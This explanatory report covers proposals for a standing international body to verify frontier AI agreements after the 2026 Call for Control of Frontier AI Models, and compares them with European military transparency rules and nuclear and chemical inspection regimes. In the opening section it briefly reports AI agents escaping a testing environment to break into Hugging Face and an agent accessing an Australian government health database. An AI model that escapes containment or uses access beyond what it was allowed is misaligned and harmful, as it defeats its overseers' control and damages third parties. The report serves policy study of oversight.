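# Standing review bodies for international AI agreements and the path from voluntary to binding verification

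## What a standing review body is and why one is proposed for AI

A standing review body is a permanent organ that examines how states carry out an agreement, with members or staff who stay in post between meetings. On 21 September 2026, a group of governments issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked members of the United Nations (UN) to consider something close to such a body for artificial intelligence (AI). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal in New York during the week world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

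### The Call and the responses to it

The first signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) are 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted at the launch. Countries that did not sign are not necessarily hostile to the call. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene a briefing on frontier AI risk two days later, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the absence of the United States and China matters a great deal. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?*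 (2026) described China as the only major developer of AI outside the United States. If that is right, the signatories want an institution to verify work that happens mostly in two countries that have not joined them.

They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as breaking into protected computer systems without human help, at which agreed measures would begin.

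Almost everything about that institution remains undecided. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing regime. The phrase "enable verification" could mean an institution that sends its own inspectors, or one that publishes test methods for governments to use on each other. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) reported that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the English text promises neither. Støre seems to favour the stronger reading. He compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).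 The text he and the other signatories endorsed does not include that comparison.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded the same day. He welcomed the leadership of Stubb and Støre and repeated their request to UN members in their own words, in a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that he "urged" states to explore an institution, which goes further than the post.

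By November he was making a request of his own. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words that The Times of Israel quoted in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. A milder version came out of the same summit: dpa-AFX, in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, quoted him asking states to "begin discussions". The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of these reports has him naming the overseer or its powers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will inherit the one-year deadline. The next dates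 on the calendar are an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Five days before the Call, when some of the people building AI were asking for a pause, Guterres explained why promises need verification. He said that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not solve the problem, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The reasoning is familiar from arms control. A state that slows its own developers is at a disadvantage immediately, and gets much of the benefit only if its rivals slow down too. If it cannot see what they are doing, it has a constant reason to suspect the worst and speed up again. Evidence about its rivals' conduct would let each state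 make its restraint depend on theirs.

AI systems can also cause damage across borders. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, as the Center on International Cooperation recounted, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed an Australian government health statistics database. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave cross-border risk as his reason for signing. In a post quoted in The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that the safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

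Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, accepts this argument as the signatories put it. President Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, by contrast, asked for a consensus-based global framework soon, The Irish Times reported. A consensus requirement would let China block anything it opposed.

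Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, made a different complaint. He told cash.ch's news agency that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the European Union and the American government could restrain them now by enforcing existing law. He is probably right about the timing. But a prosecution in one country would do little to show its government what laboratories elsewhere are doing, whether the prosecutor is in Brussels, Washington or Beijing. An international body is supposed to provide that information.

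### One training run, from announcement to enforcement

Developers make a model by *training* it, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. This process is called a *training run*, and for a frontier model it can last months. *Compute* is the amount of arithmetic a run uses, measured in operations, though people also use the word for the chips that do the arithmetic. The chips sit in a *data centre*, a building that supplies thousands of them with power and cooling. *Model evaluation* means testing what a model can do and whether it follows its instructions.

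Suppose a group of states agrees to three duties. Each government must tell the others thirty days before a company on its territory starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a number used here only for illustration. It must also report every January on the past year's runs, and forbid the release of the resulting models until independent evaluators have tested them.

In March, a company in Country A prepares a training run. Its government tells the other members the site, the start date and the expected size (3 × 10²⁶ operations). This is a *notification*, a message to other states about a particular event, sent before or soon after it happens.

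The following January, Country A files a *declaration*, a regular statement of what it holds or does in the field the agreement covers. The declaration lists every run of the year, with its size, site and test results. A government tempted to cheat could skip a notification just by keeping quiet, and the others might never notice, but leaving the same run out of a declaration would put a false statement on record.

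*Review* begins when someone assigned to examine the declaration reads it. Suppose the reviewer sees that it lists 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while the March message listed 3 × 10²⁶. The reviewer asks why and is told that the company extended the run by two months. That may well be true, but the explanation comes from Country A, like everything else in the file.

*Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments. For this, the reviewers will want evidence that Country A did not write itself. Some of the checking is arithmetic. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and about 5 × 10²⁶ in 150. Anyone who can estimate the number of chips from sales records or the size of the power supply can judge whether the account of the extra two months is plausible.

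One way to get such evidence is an *inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the site. Suppose they count 200,000 chips, enough to have done twice the declared work in the same time. The company could have done that extra work, or it could have used half the chips to serve its customers, which the agreement allows. The inspectors would need records of what ran on which chips to tell the difference. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether the company met its duty to test the model before release. To check that, someone would need access to the model and the test results, which may be in another building.

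*Enforcement* is the response to a finding of breach. The other members might suspend Country A's rights under the agreement or stop selling it chips. The inspectors need not take part, and the verification body may have no power to punish. States can also impose penalties when no body has verified anything.

These distinctions help sort out what people have been asking for. The hotline for high-risk AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September is a channel for notification. Two speakers at the Security Council briefing that month asked for different things, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, which is also notification. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked for systems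 of evaluation and verification through which states could assess frontier capabilities. Both requests could easily be called "oversight", but they are very different.

The progression from messages to visits has a precedent outside AI. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Ioana Puscas of the UN's disarmament research institute traces it through the history of confidence-building measures, which states use to show one another that they are not preparing the military action the others fear. Thirty-five states agreed in 1975 on voluntary notification and observation of major military activities in Europe, and by 1990 the successor document covered on-site inspections.

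Verifying an AI agreement is awkward because, as in the example, Country A makes the promise but a company owns the chips, the logs and the model. The Call asks companies to give evaluators sufficient access, and it asks states for an institution that enables verification. That institution would have to connect states' promises to companies' systems, most likely through national laws that require companies to provide that access.

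### Bodies that resemble a standing review body

States have several other ways to review how an agreement is working, and some of them closely resemble a standing body from the outside.

A periodic review conference is a meeting, held every few years, where delegates discuss how an agreement has worked and try to adopt a document. If Country A files a declaration with little detail in the second year of a five-year cycle, nobody is responsible for asking about it until the fifth.

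States form an ad hoc investigation team to look into one event after a suspicion arises, and dissolve it once it has reported. Such a team can be very intrusive, but its members have not regularly read the declarations of the country under investigation, so they have little sense of what is normal there. States must also agree to create the team while those concerned are in dispute.

A scientific panel assesses the state of knowledge. It might report that models above a certain size tend to acquire some dangerous skill, but it would not check whether a particular country had kept a promise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is this kind of body. According to Xinhua, Guterres described it to the Security Council as giving all countries the same evidence to work from.

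A standing review body has a mandate to examine what countries report, and the people who hold that mandate stay in their posts from month to month. It is most easily confused with a secretariat that only files reports, which may also be permanent, with an office and a full-time staff. When Country A submits a declaration, such a secretariat translates, circulates and stores it. Its staff may notice that the figures for January and March are inconsistent, but they have no mandate to say so.

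It is unclear whether the institution in the Call would meet this test. A few officials with a contact list could convene states when a model crosses a threshold, and an annual committee could set standards. Only the verification role strongly suggests people who stay in post and examine conduct, and even that depends on what "enable" turns out to mean.

### Permanence, obligation and intrusiveness

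People debating standing review bodies tend to conflate three questions whose answers can vary independently: whether the body is permanent, whether the agreement binds its members, and how much access the body has to their territory and secrets.

Permanence, obligation and intrusiveness are separate features of a review arrangement, and they can vary independently. A permanent office whose staff examine whatever AI declarations governments choose to send is a standing review body, even though governments owe it nothing and its staff review only documents. If the same governments signed a treaty making the January declaration compulsory, they would take on an obligation, but the staff's work would stay the same. If the declarations stayed voluntary and Country A invited the staff into its data centre to count chips, the work would be much more intrusive, but Country A would still have no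 obligation and could withdraw the invitation at any time. A treaty could also impose an intrusive obligation without a permanent body, by requiring Country A to admit a team that its fellow members assemble for each visit and disband afterwards.

A government that objects to "a permanent international body" may be objecting to compulsory powers rather than to permanence. Trump objected to a "scheme of control". That complaint applies to compulsory inspections, whether or not a permanent body carries them out, but not to an office that only reads voluntary reports.

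A stronger version of the American worry is that the three questions, though logically separate, may not stay separate in practice. A permanent staff gathers files and expertise, and gains an interest in expanding its work. Governments that have reported voluntarily for ten years may struggle to explain why reporting should not be mandatory. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He fears that states will agree to something harmless and later find that it has grown. People who want an inspectorate often hope for the same process. We can look to the record of earlier regimes to see whether this happens, how often, and what triggers it.

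## Voluntary, politically binding and legally binding: European military transparency since 1975

Since 1975 European governments, the United States and Canada have notified one another of their large military exercises. The notices were voluntary at first, but in 1986 the states agreed, without a treaty, to inspections that none of them could refuse. This is the clearest evidence that states can be obliged to admit inspectors without a treaty, contrary to what people who want a body to verify AI agreements often assume. Both this arrangement and a treaty from the same period later broke down.

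### Legal form and strictness

A measure is *voluntary* if a state may decline it without giving other states grounds for complaint. A measure is *politically binding* if governments have promised it in a text that is not a treaty. A government that breaks such a promise can lose its reputation and its partners' cooperation, but nobody gains a legal claim against it. A measure is *legally binding* if a treaty or another source of international law requires it. The other parties can then call a breach unlawful and use whatever remedies the law allows, such as suspending their own obligations.

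Governments deliberately choose whether to make an agreement legally binding, and they label it accordingly. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN. In 1990 a group of states asked France to pass their joint declaration to the UN with a note that it could not be registered under that article. The German journal Blätter printed the declaration next to a treaty from the same year, and the note is the quickest way to tell the two apart.

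The strictness of a commitment is separate from its legal force. It depends on whether a state "will" or "may" do something, whether it can refuse, and how exact the numbers and deadlines are. If a treaty said only that its parties "may" report their large AI training runs, no government would have to report anything, even if parliaments ratified the treaty and the UN registered it. A communiqué in which governments promised to admit inspectors to any data centre within 36 hours, with no right of refusal, would be very strict but have no legal force.

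The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal drew a related distinction in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They reserve "hard law" for commitments that are legally binding and precise, and that delegate the authority to interpret and apply them. Commitments that are weaker on any of these dimensions are "soft law". In their terms, the European rules on military exercises became extremely precise but remained soft on legal obligation and delegation.

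### Helsinki, 1975

When a country gathers divisions near a border for an exercise, its neighbours cannot easily tell whether it is about to attack. Thirty-five states negotiated the first transparency measures at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the predecessor of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). An OSCE history explains the measures as a response to this fear of surprise attack. A US government paper in the Ford Library called them "modest but significant" and recorded that smaller European countries had pressed for them.

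Under the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), which leaders signed in Helsinki, a state would notify all the others at least 21 days before any manoeuvre exceeding 25,000 troops. The notice would give the purpose, the area, the dates and the size of the forces. States could also give notice of smaller manoeuvres. They would invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", so the host chose whom to invite, how many, and on what conditions, and there were no inspections.

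In the main promise, the drafters wrote that states "will" give notice of their large manoeuvres, but they also recorded that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis". A government that gave no notice of a manoeuvre with 30,000 troops would therefore be failing to do what it had said it would, but it could answer that it had only agreed to act voluntarily.

The promise was weaker still for states whose territory extended beyond Europe, which had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their frontier with another European participant. This exempted most of the Soviet Union, including the area around Moscow.

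### Stockholm, 1986

At a follow-up meeting in Madrid that ended in 1983, the same states agreed on terms for a new negotiation. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), the measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and applicable to all of Europe as far as the Urals. The Soviet Union had thus agreed in principle to open its European territory before the states settled what verification would involve.

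The negotiators met in Stockholm from January 1984. Their deadline was 19 September 1986, but they stopped the conference clock that evening and continued until the 22nd. Under the document they adopted, a state had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades. For exercises of at least 17,000 troops, it had to invite up to two observers from every other participating state. Every November it had to circulate a calendar of the next year's notifiable exercises. It could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless that calendar included it, or one of more than 75,000 unless it had announced the plan a year before the calendar.

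Inspection was the main novelty. A government that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. It had to state its reasons, but a dispute over them could not delay the visit. The receiving government had to agree within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They brought their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and their government sent a report to every participating state.

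No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The ban on refusing inspections applied only within these limits, so a state could turn down a fourth request however suspicious the circumstances. An ally could use up one of the three inspections with a friendly visit. Hosts could also close ships, vehicles, aircraft and sensitive installations to the inspectors, but they had to keep closed areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide a notifiable exercise.

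These measures were only politically binding, as the negotiators stated in the document's closing paragraphs. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, rightly observed that, as a result, no state could mass its forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection.

### Why the Soviet Union gave way

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, and for the first eighteen months in Stockholm its negotiators preferred general declarations to concrete measures. It then conceded one point after another within nine months. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1986) traced the sequence. On 15 January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would postpone the question of naval activities, which the Soviets had insisted on including. Next, his negotiators accepted the annual calendar and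 the 42 days' notice. Finally, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, came to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept automatic inspection from the air.

The concession had limits, and the negotiators argued over them until the end. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported that Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted inspections to cover notifiable exercises and force transfers, but not every movement of troops outside their garrisons. Moscow wanted notification to begin at 18,000 troops and the West wanted 6,000. They settled on 13,000. In the last weeks, delegates were still arguing about whether observers could bring their own binoculars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. They eventually agreed that observers could, if the host examined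 and approved the binoculars.

The timing suggests that Moscow accepted inspection because a new leadership chose to. Gorbachev made the first concession less than a year after taking power and shortly after meeting President Reagan in Geneva, a summit that the U.S. Department of State credits with giving the talks political impetus. It is much harder to argue that eleven years of Helsinki notices had gradually made the Soviet military comfortable with inspectors, since the Helsinki rules had never exposed it to any.

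The Soviet Union also gained from the document, which opens with a long declaration against the threat or use of force, the kind of text it had wanted from the start. It gained the right to inspect NATO territory in Europe, including the American forces stationed there. But the zone did not extend across the Atlantic, so the United States could inspect Soviet territory without opening its own. The Soviet government probably accepted these unequal terms for political reasons that went well beyond the exchange of inspections.

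The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* noted that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. An American team carried out the first such inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Other governments in both East and West soon used the same right.

States also adapted to the thresholds. The Czechoslovak military journal Vojenské rozhledy (1988) complained that the number of exercises large enough to require notification had fallen from 30 in 1986 to 17. It accused NATO members of redesigning their training to avoid notification, and claimed that West Germany was holding divisional exercises with 10,000 to 12,000 troops, just under the limit. A Warsaw Pact journal had reason to suspect the worst of NATO, and states may also have chosen smaller exercises because they cost less and were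 less alarming, which was partly the point of the agreement. But the threshold did give states an incentive to stay below it, and AI developers would face the same incentive if a reporting duty began at a fixed amount of computation.

### The Vienna Documents

In November 1990 the CSCE states merged the Stockholm rules with a new set in the *Vienna Document 1990*. They kept the thresholds for exercises and added a yearly exchange of information about their armies. Each state would list its units down to brigade or regiment level, with their locations, authorised strength and major weapons. It would also report its military budget and its plans for deploying new equipment.

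Other states could check these lists through *evaluation visits*. A state had to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reported, or part of sixty, up to fifteen visits. A state with 130 units, for example, had to accept three. Two visitors arrived on five days' notice and spent up to twelve hours with a unit, comparing its people and equipment with the declared figures. The host could turn a visit down if the unit was unavailable, but only five times a year and for no more than thirty days in total.

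The document also let a worried government demand an explanation of *unusual military activities*, meaning unscheduled and militarily significant movements of forces away from their normal bases. The other state had to reply within 48 hours. If the reply did not satisfy the government that asked, it could call a meeting with that state or with all participating states, to be held within another 48 hours.

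The 1992 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, lowered the threshold for notification to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and for observers to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also set firm limits on the exercises themselves. No state could hold more than one exercise of over 40,000 troops in two years, or more than six a year with between 13,000 and 40,000. The same politically binding document included a voluntary measure, which encouraged states to host visits "at their discretion" when an activity caused concern.

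### One exercise under three sets of rules

Suppose a state plans a ten-day exercise for 20,000 troops, organised as two divisions, starting on 1 June.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification starts at | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | if the host chooses | compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops | compulsory invitation from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
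| Inspections a state must accept | none | three a year | three a year, plus evaluation visits |
| Refusal within the quota | no inspections to refuse | not allowed | not allowed |
| Duties for the exercise of 20,000 | none | announce, invite, admit inspectors | the same, and count it towards the limit of six |

In 1975 the government could have held this exercise without telling anyone. Its neighbours might have noticed trains full of tanks or photographed them from satellites, but they would have had no agreed basis for asking questions.

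Under the Stockholm rules, the government would have put the exercise in its calendar by 15 November of the year before. It would have sent the detailed notice by 20 April and invited up to 68 observers, two from each of the other 34 states. If a neighbour suspected that the real number of troops was 45,000, it could have sent inspectors while they were still in the field. The 1990 edition kept these duties and let other states visit the divisions' home bases at other times of the year. From 1992 the state could hold only six exercises in that size range, so if it had already held six, it would have had to cancel or shrink this one.

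The rules had one large gap, which covered exercises that a government ordered without warning its own troops. The government had to notify other states only when such an exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The exception makes sense because armies need to practise responding to an alarm. But an army preparing a surprise attack also moves without notice, and in those first three days other states would have had to rely on inspections and satellites.

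### The Conflict Prevention Centre and the annual meeting

In 1990 the states added a permanent Conflict Prevention Centre and an annual implementation assessment meeting. The Centre keeps a list of contact points for hazardous military incidents and hosts the meetings that governments call about unusual activities. It also hosts the annual meeting, where governments discuss how the measures are working and clarify questions. Under the 1990 document, neither the Centre nor the annual meeting can order an inspection, judge a declaration or find a state in breach.

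Governments carry out the inspections themselves. A British or Soviet team requested the visit, carried it out and wrote the report, and each government drew its own conclusions. By the definition at the start, this is not a standing review body, because nobody in a continuing post has a mandate to examine states' declarations. Even the annual meeting seems designed to avoid confrontation. For instance, the participants' failure to agree on the next year's agenda was not a sufficient reason to prolong the meeting.

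States carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document between 1992 and 2012, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. This record shows that governments can sustain intrusive inspection for two decades without a treaty or an international inspectorate. But relations between the main military powers were fairly good for most of those years, so the record does not show how well the arrangement would work if a government had something serious to hide.

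### Russia and the Vienna Document since 2022

Russia rejected the system gradually. In 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, it still used its rights under the Vienna Document to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland.

The serious test came in early 2022. On 26 January Russia voluntarily briefed the other states about its exercise with Belarus and said that the numbers did not exceed the threshold for notification. A week later it dismissed concern about an invasion of Ukraine as "hysteria". Other governments then triggered the provisions on unusual military activities, and Russia attended none of the meetings it should have, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026). Ukraine had called one of those meetings, on 15 February, after Russia failed to answer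 its request for details of the build-up. Russia began its full-scale invasion nine days later.

This British account comes from a government that supports Ukraine, and Russia's account is very different. Russia claims that Western states destroyed the OSCE by abandoning its founding principles. Britain rejected that charge in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE* (2026). But Russia's complaint is about who ruined European security, and it does not explain Russia's absence in February 2022.

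Russia would probably have stayed away from the meeting in Vienna even if its duty to explain had been in a treaty rather than a politically binding document. It was about to violate the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force, which is as legally binding as any rule between states.

The episode reveals a weakness in the document's design. Russia's claim about the size of its exercise was one that inspectors could check, but the document set no penalty for a state that obstructed the process and provided no independent staff to report on it. The other governments could only draw conclusions from Russia's silence. A state with an innocent explanation has good reason to give it, so the unanswered request was a warning, but it did not stop the war.

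The forum has survived but is in poor shape. In February 2026 Britain used it to ask Russia what practical steps it would take to make large or prolonged military activities more transparent. Britain was also still waiting for answers to its 2025 questions about Russian incursions into NATO airspace. The OSCE had no regular budget from 2021 until March 2026, because a budget needs the consent of all 57 participating states, and it then cut more than a hundred posts, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). When ministers met in early December, they had not agreed on who would chair the organisation in 2027. Russia systematically blocks candidates from NATO countries, and there are also vetoes from Turkey and the European Union, according to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026).

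At a conference in June, the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising the rules by relying less on numerical limits and replacing periodic exchanges of old data with a continuous shared picture of military activity (Vindobona, *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*, 2026). Any such change needs Russia's consent. In September, Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, told the state outlet Sputnik that he did not expect even a discussion of the causes of Europe's security crisis in the near future (*West not Ready to Address Europe’s Security Crisis*, 2026).

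### The treaty on conventional forces

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a useful comparison because it covered many of the same armies and was legally binding. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, two days after they and the other CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document. The treaty limited their tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and included detailed protocols on exchanging information, destroying surplus weapons and conducting inspections.

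Within a year the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and the ceilings, which assumed two opposing blocs, were out of date. The parties signed an amended version in Istanbul in November 1999. The Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad (2001), printed the text as it would read once the amendment entered into force, but the amendment never did. NATO governments withheld ratification because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023. NATO's members suspended the treaty in response to the withdrawal.

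The legally binding treaty lost Russia's cooperation fifteen years before the politically binding Vienna Document faced its worst failure. But the treaty limited how many weapons Russia could keep and where, so Russia had more to gain by leaving it. The difference in timing therefore doesn't show that political commitments last longer than treaties. Russia's suspension of the treaty also complicated negotiations on updating the Vienna Document, according to another copy of the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*.

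The difference in form did matter when the rules needed revision. Governments issued new editions of the Vienna Document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011 without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. Russia initiated the decisions that led to the 2011 edition after it had stopped carrying out the treaty. Every party had to ratify the amended treaty, so any of them could hold it up over a separate dispute.

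Legal form may have mattered more at the beginning. While the treaty worked, its parties destroyed or converted tens of thousands of heavy weapons, which none of them could quickly replace. A government can stop sending out notices of its exercises the next year if its neighbours stop, but it has much more to lose if they break their word after it has cut up its tanks, so it has good reason to want their parliaments committed first.

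## On-site inspection in nuclear and chemical arms control

Under the European arrangements, governments sent their own officers to inspect one another. For nuclear and chemical weapons, governments have given this job to permanent international staffs with treaty rights of access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Both have inspected declared sites for decades, mostly without trouble. They have found it much harder to enter undeclared sites, and since June 2025 Iran has also kept the IAEA out of some declared ones.

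### Who starts an inspection, and whether a state can refuse it

In a *routine inspection*, the organisation's staff visit a declared facility as part of their regular work. In a *special inspection*, the IAEA's staff ask for more than their usual access because they are not satisfied with what a state has told them. In a *challenge inspection*, one state demands that inspectors visit a place in another state because it suspects a breach. *Short-notice* refers only to how much warning the state gets, so a routine inspection can also be a short-notice one. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for its agreements with most countries, allows inspectors to make some routine visits with no warning.

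| Inspection | Who starts it | Where inspectors may go | Warning | Can the state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, routine | IAEA staff | agreed points in declared facilities | a week, 24 hours or none | no |
| Nuclear, special | IAEA staff | additional places, in agreement with the state | settled in consultations | it can object, but the IAEA's Board can demand access |
| Nuclear, under the Additional Protocol | IAEA staff | anywhere on a declared site, and some places elsewhere | 24 hours, or two during a visit | no, though for some places it can offer a substitute |
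| Chemical, routine | OPCW staff | declared weapons sites and chemical plants | depends on the type of site | no |
| Chemical, challenge | another member state | any place in the country | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | no, but it can limit what the team sees |

"No" in the last column means that a refusal would break the agreement. The inspectors are unarmed, so if the guards keep the gate shut, the inspectors can only go back and report it.

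### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a government declares three stores that hold ten kilograms of plutonium each. If inspectors weigh the contents and find ten kilograms in each, they have shown that the declaration is *correct*. They haven't shown that it is *complete*, because the government could have a fourth store that it didn't declare.

Checking that a government's declaration is correct is a limited job because the government lists the places to visit, but checking that it is complete is open-ended because nobody can search every building in a country. Inspectors therefore look for signs that something is missing from the declaration, such as an unexplained purchase of specialised equipment, a heavily guarded building in a satellite photograph, or uranium particles where there should be none. They then need the right to investigate at places that aren't on the list. *Verifying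 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task for AI in the same way, between declared and undeclared uses of large-scale computing.

### Nuclear safeguards before 1991

The IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, called *safeguards*, at first applied only to particular supplies and facilities. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1965 system, under which a country that imported a reactor might accept safeguards on that reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produced. If the country then built a second reactor with its own design and uranium, inspectors had no right to enter it. The system's general rules bound a country only as far as its own agreement incorporated them.

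The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made the duty much broader. Each member without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* shows that every such agreement repeats this promise in its preamble. Agreements based on the 1972 model, known as INFCIRC/153, cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Joining the NPT is voluntary, but a state that joins without nuclear weapons must conclude this agreement with the IAEA.

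The safeguards work much like a bank audit. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, a state sends an initial report of all its nuclear material, and inspectors verify it. The state divides its facilities into accounting areas and reports what enters and leaves each one. From time to time the operators also measure everything that is physically there. The inspectors can then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

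material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and then measures 517 has 3 kilograms unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate only to within 4 kilograms, the difference may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone may have taken the material. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so small measurement errors matter a great deal in a large plant. Seals and cameras help because they can show whether anyone opened a container between inspections.

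The 1972 model protects the state as well as the inspectors' access. Inspectors on routine visits may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance, and may see only the records the agreement requires. They can spend no more than a sixth of one person's working year at an ordinary reactor. The state may object to individual inspectors and have its officials accompany the rest. It can also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, after reaching an arrangement with the IAEA.

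The model did allow special inspections when the IAEA doubted that a state's declaration was complete. If the IAEA finds a state's information and explanations inadequate, the two must consult at once, and inspectors may then visit additional locations "in agreement with the State". A dispute over whether inspectors need the access can go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors or to arbitration. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even before the dispute is settled. The IAEA therefore had the legal power to look beyond the declaration from the early 1970s, but for twenty years it almost never used it.

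### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors wherever they wanted to go. They found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons, and some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, near the buildings they had been visiting. The discovery shows how much inspectors can find with unrestricted access. They are likely to get such access only rarely, because Iraq accepted it under the terms of a ceasefire and would never have granted it in a safeguards agreement.

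North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

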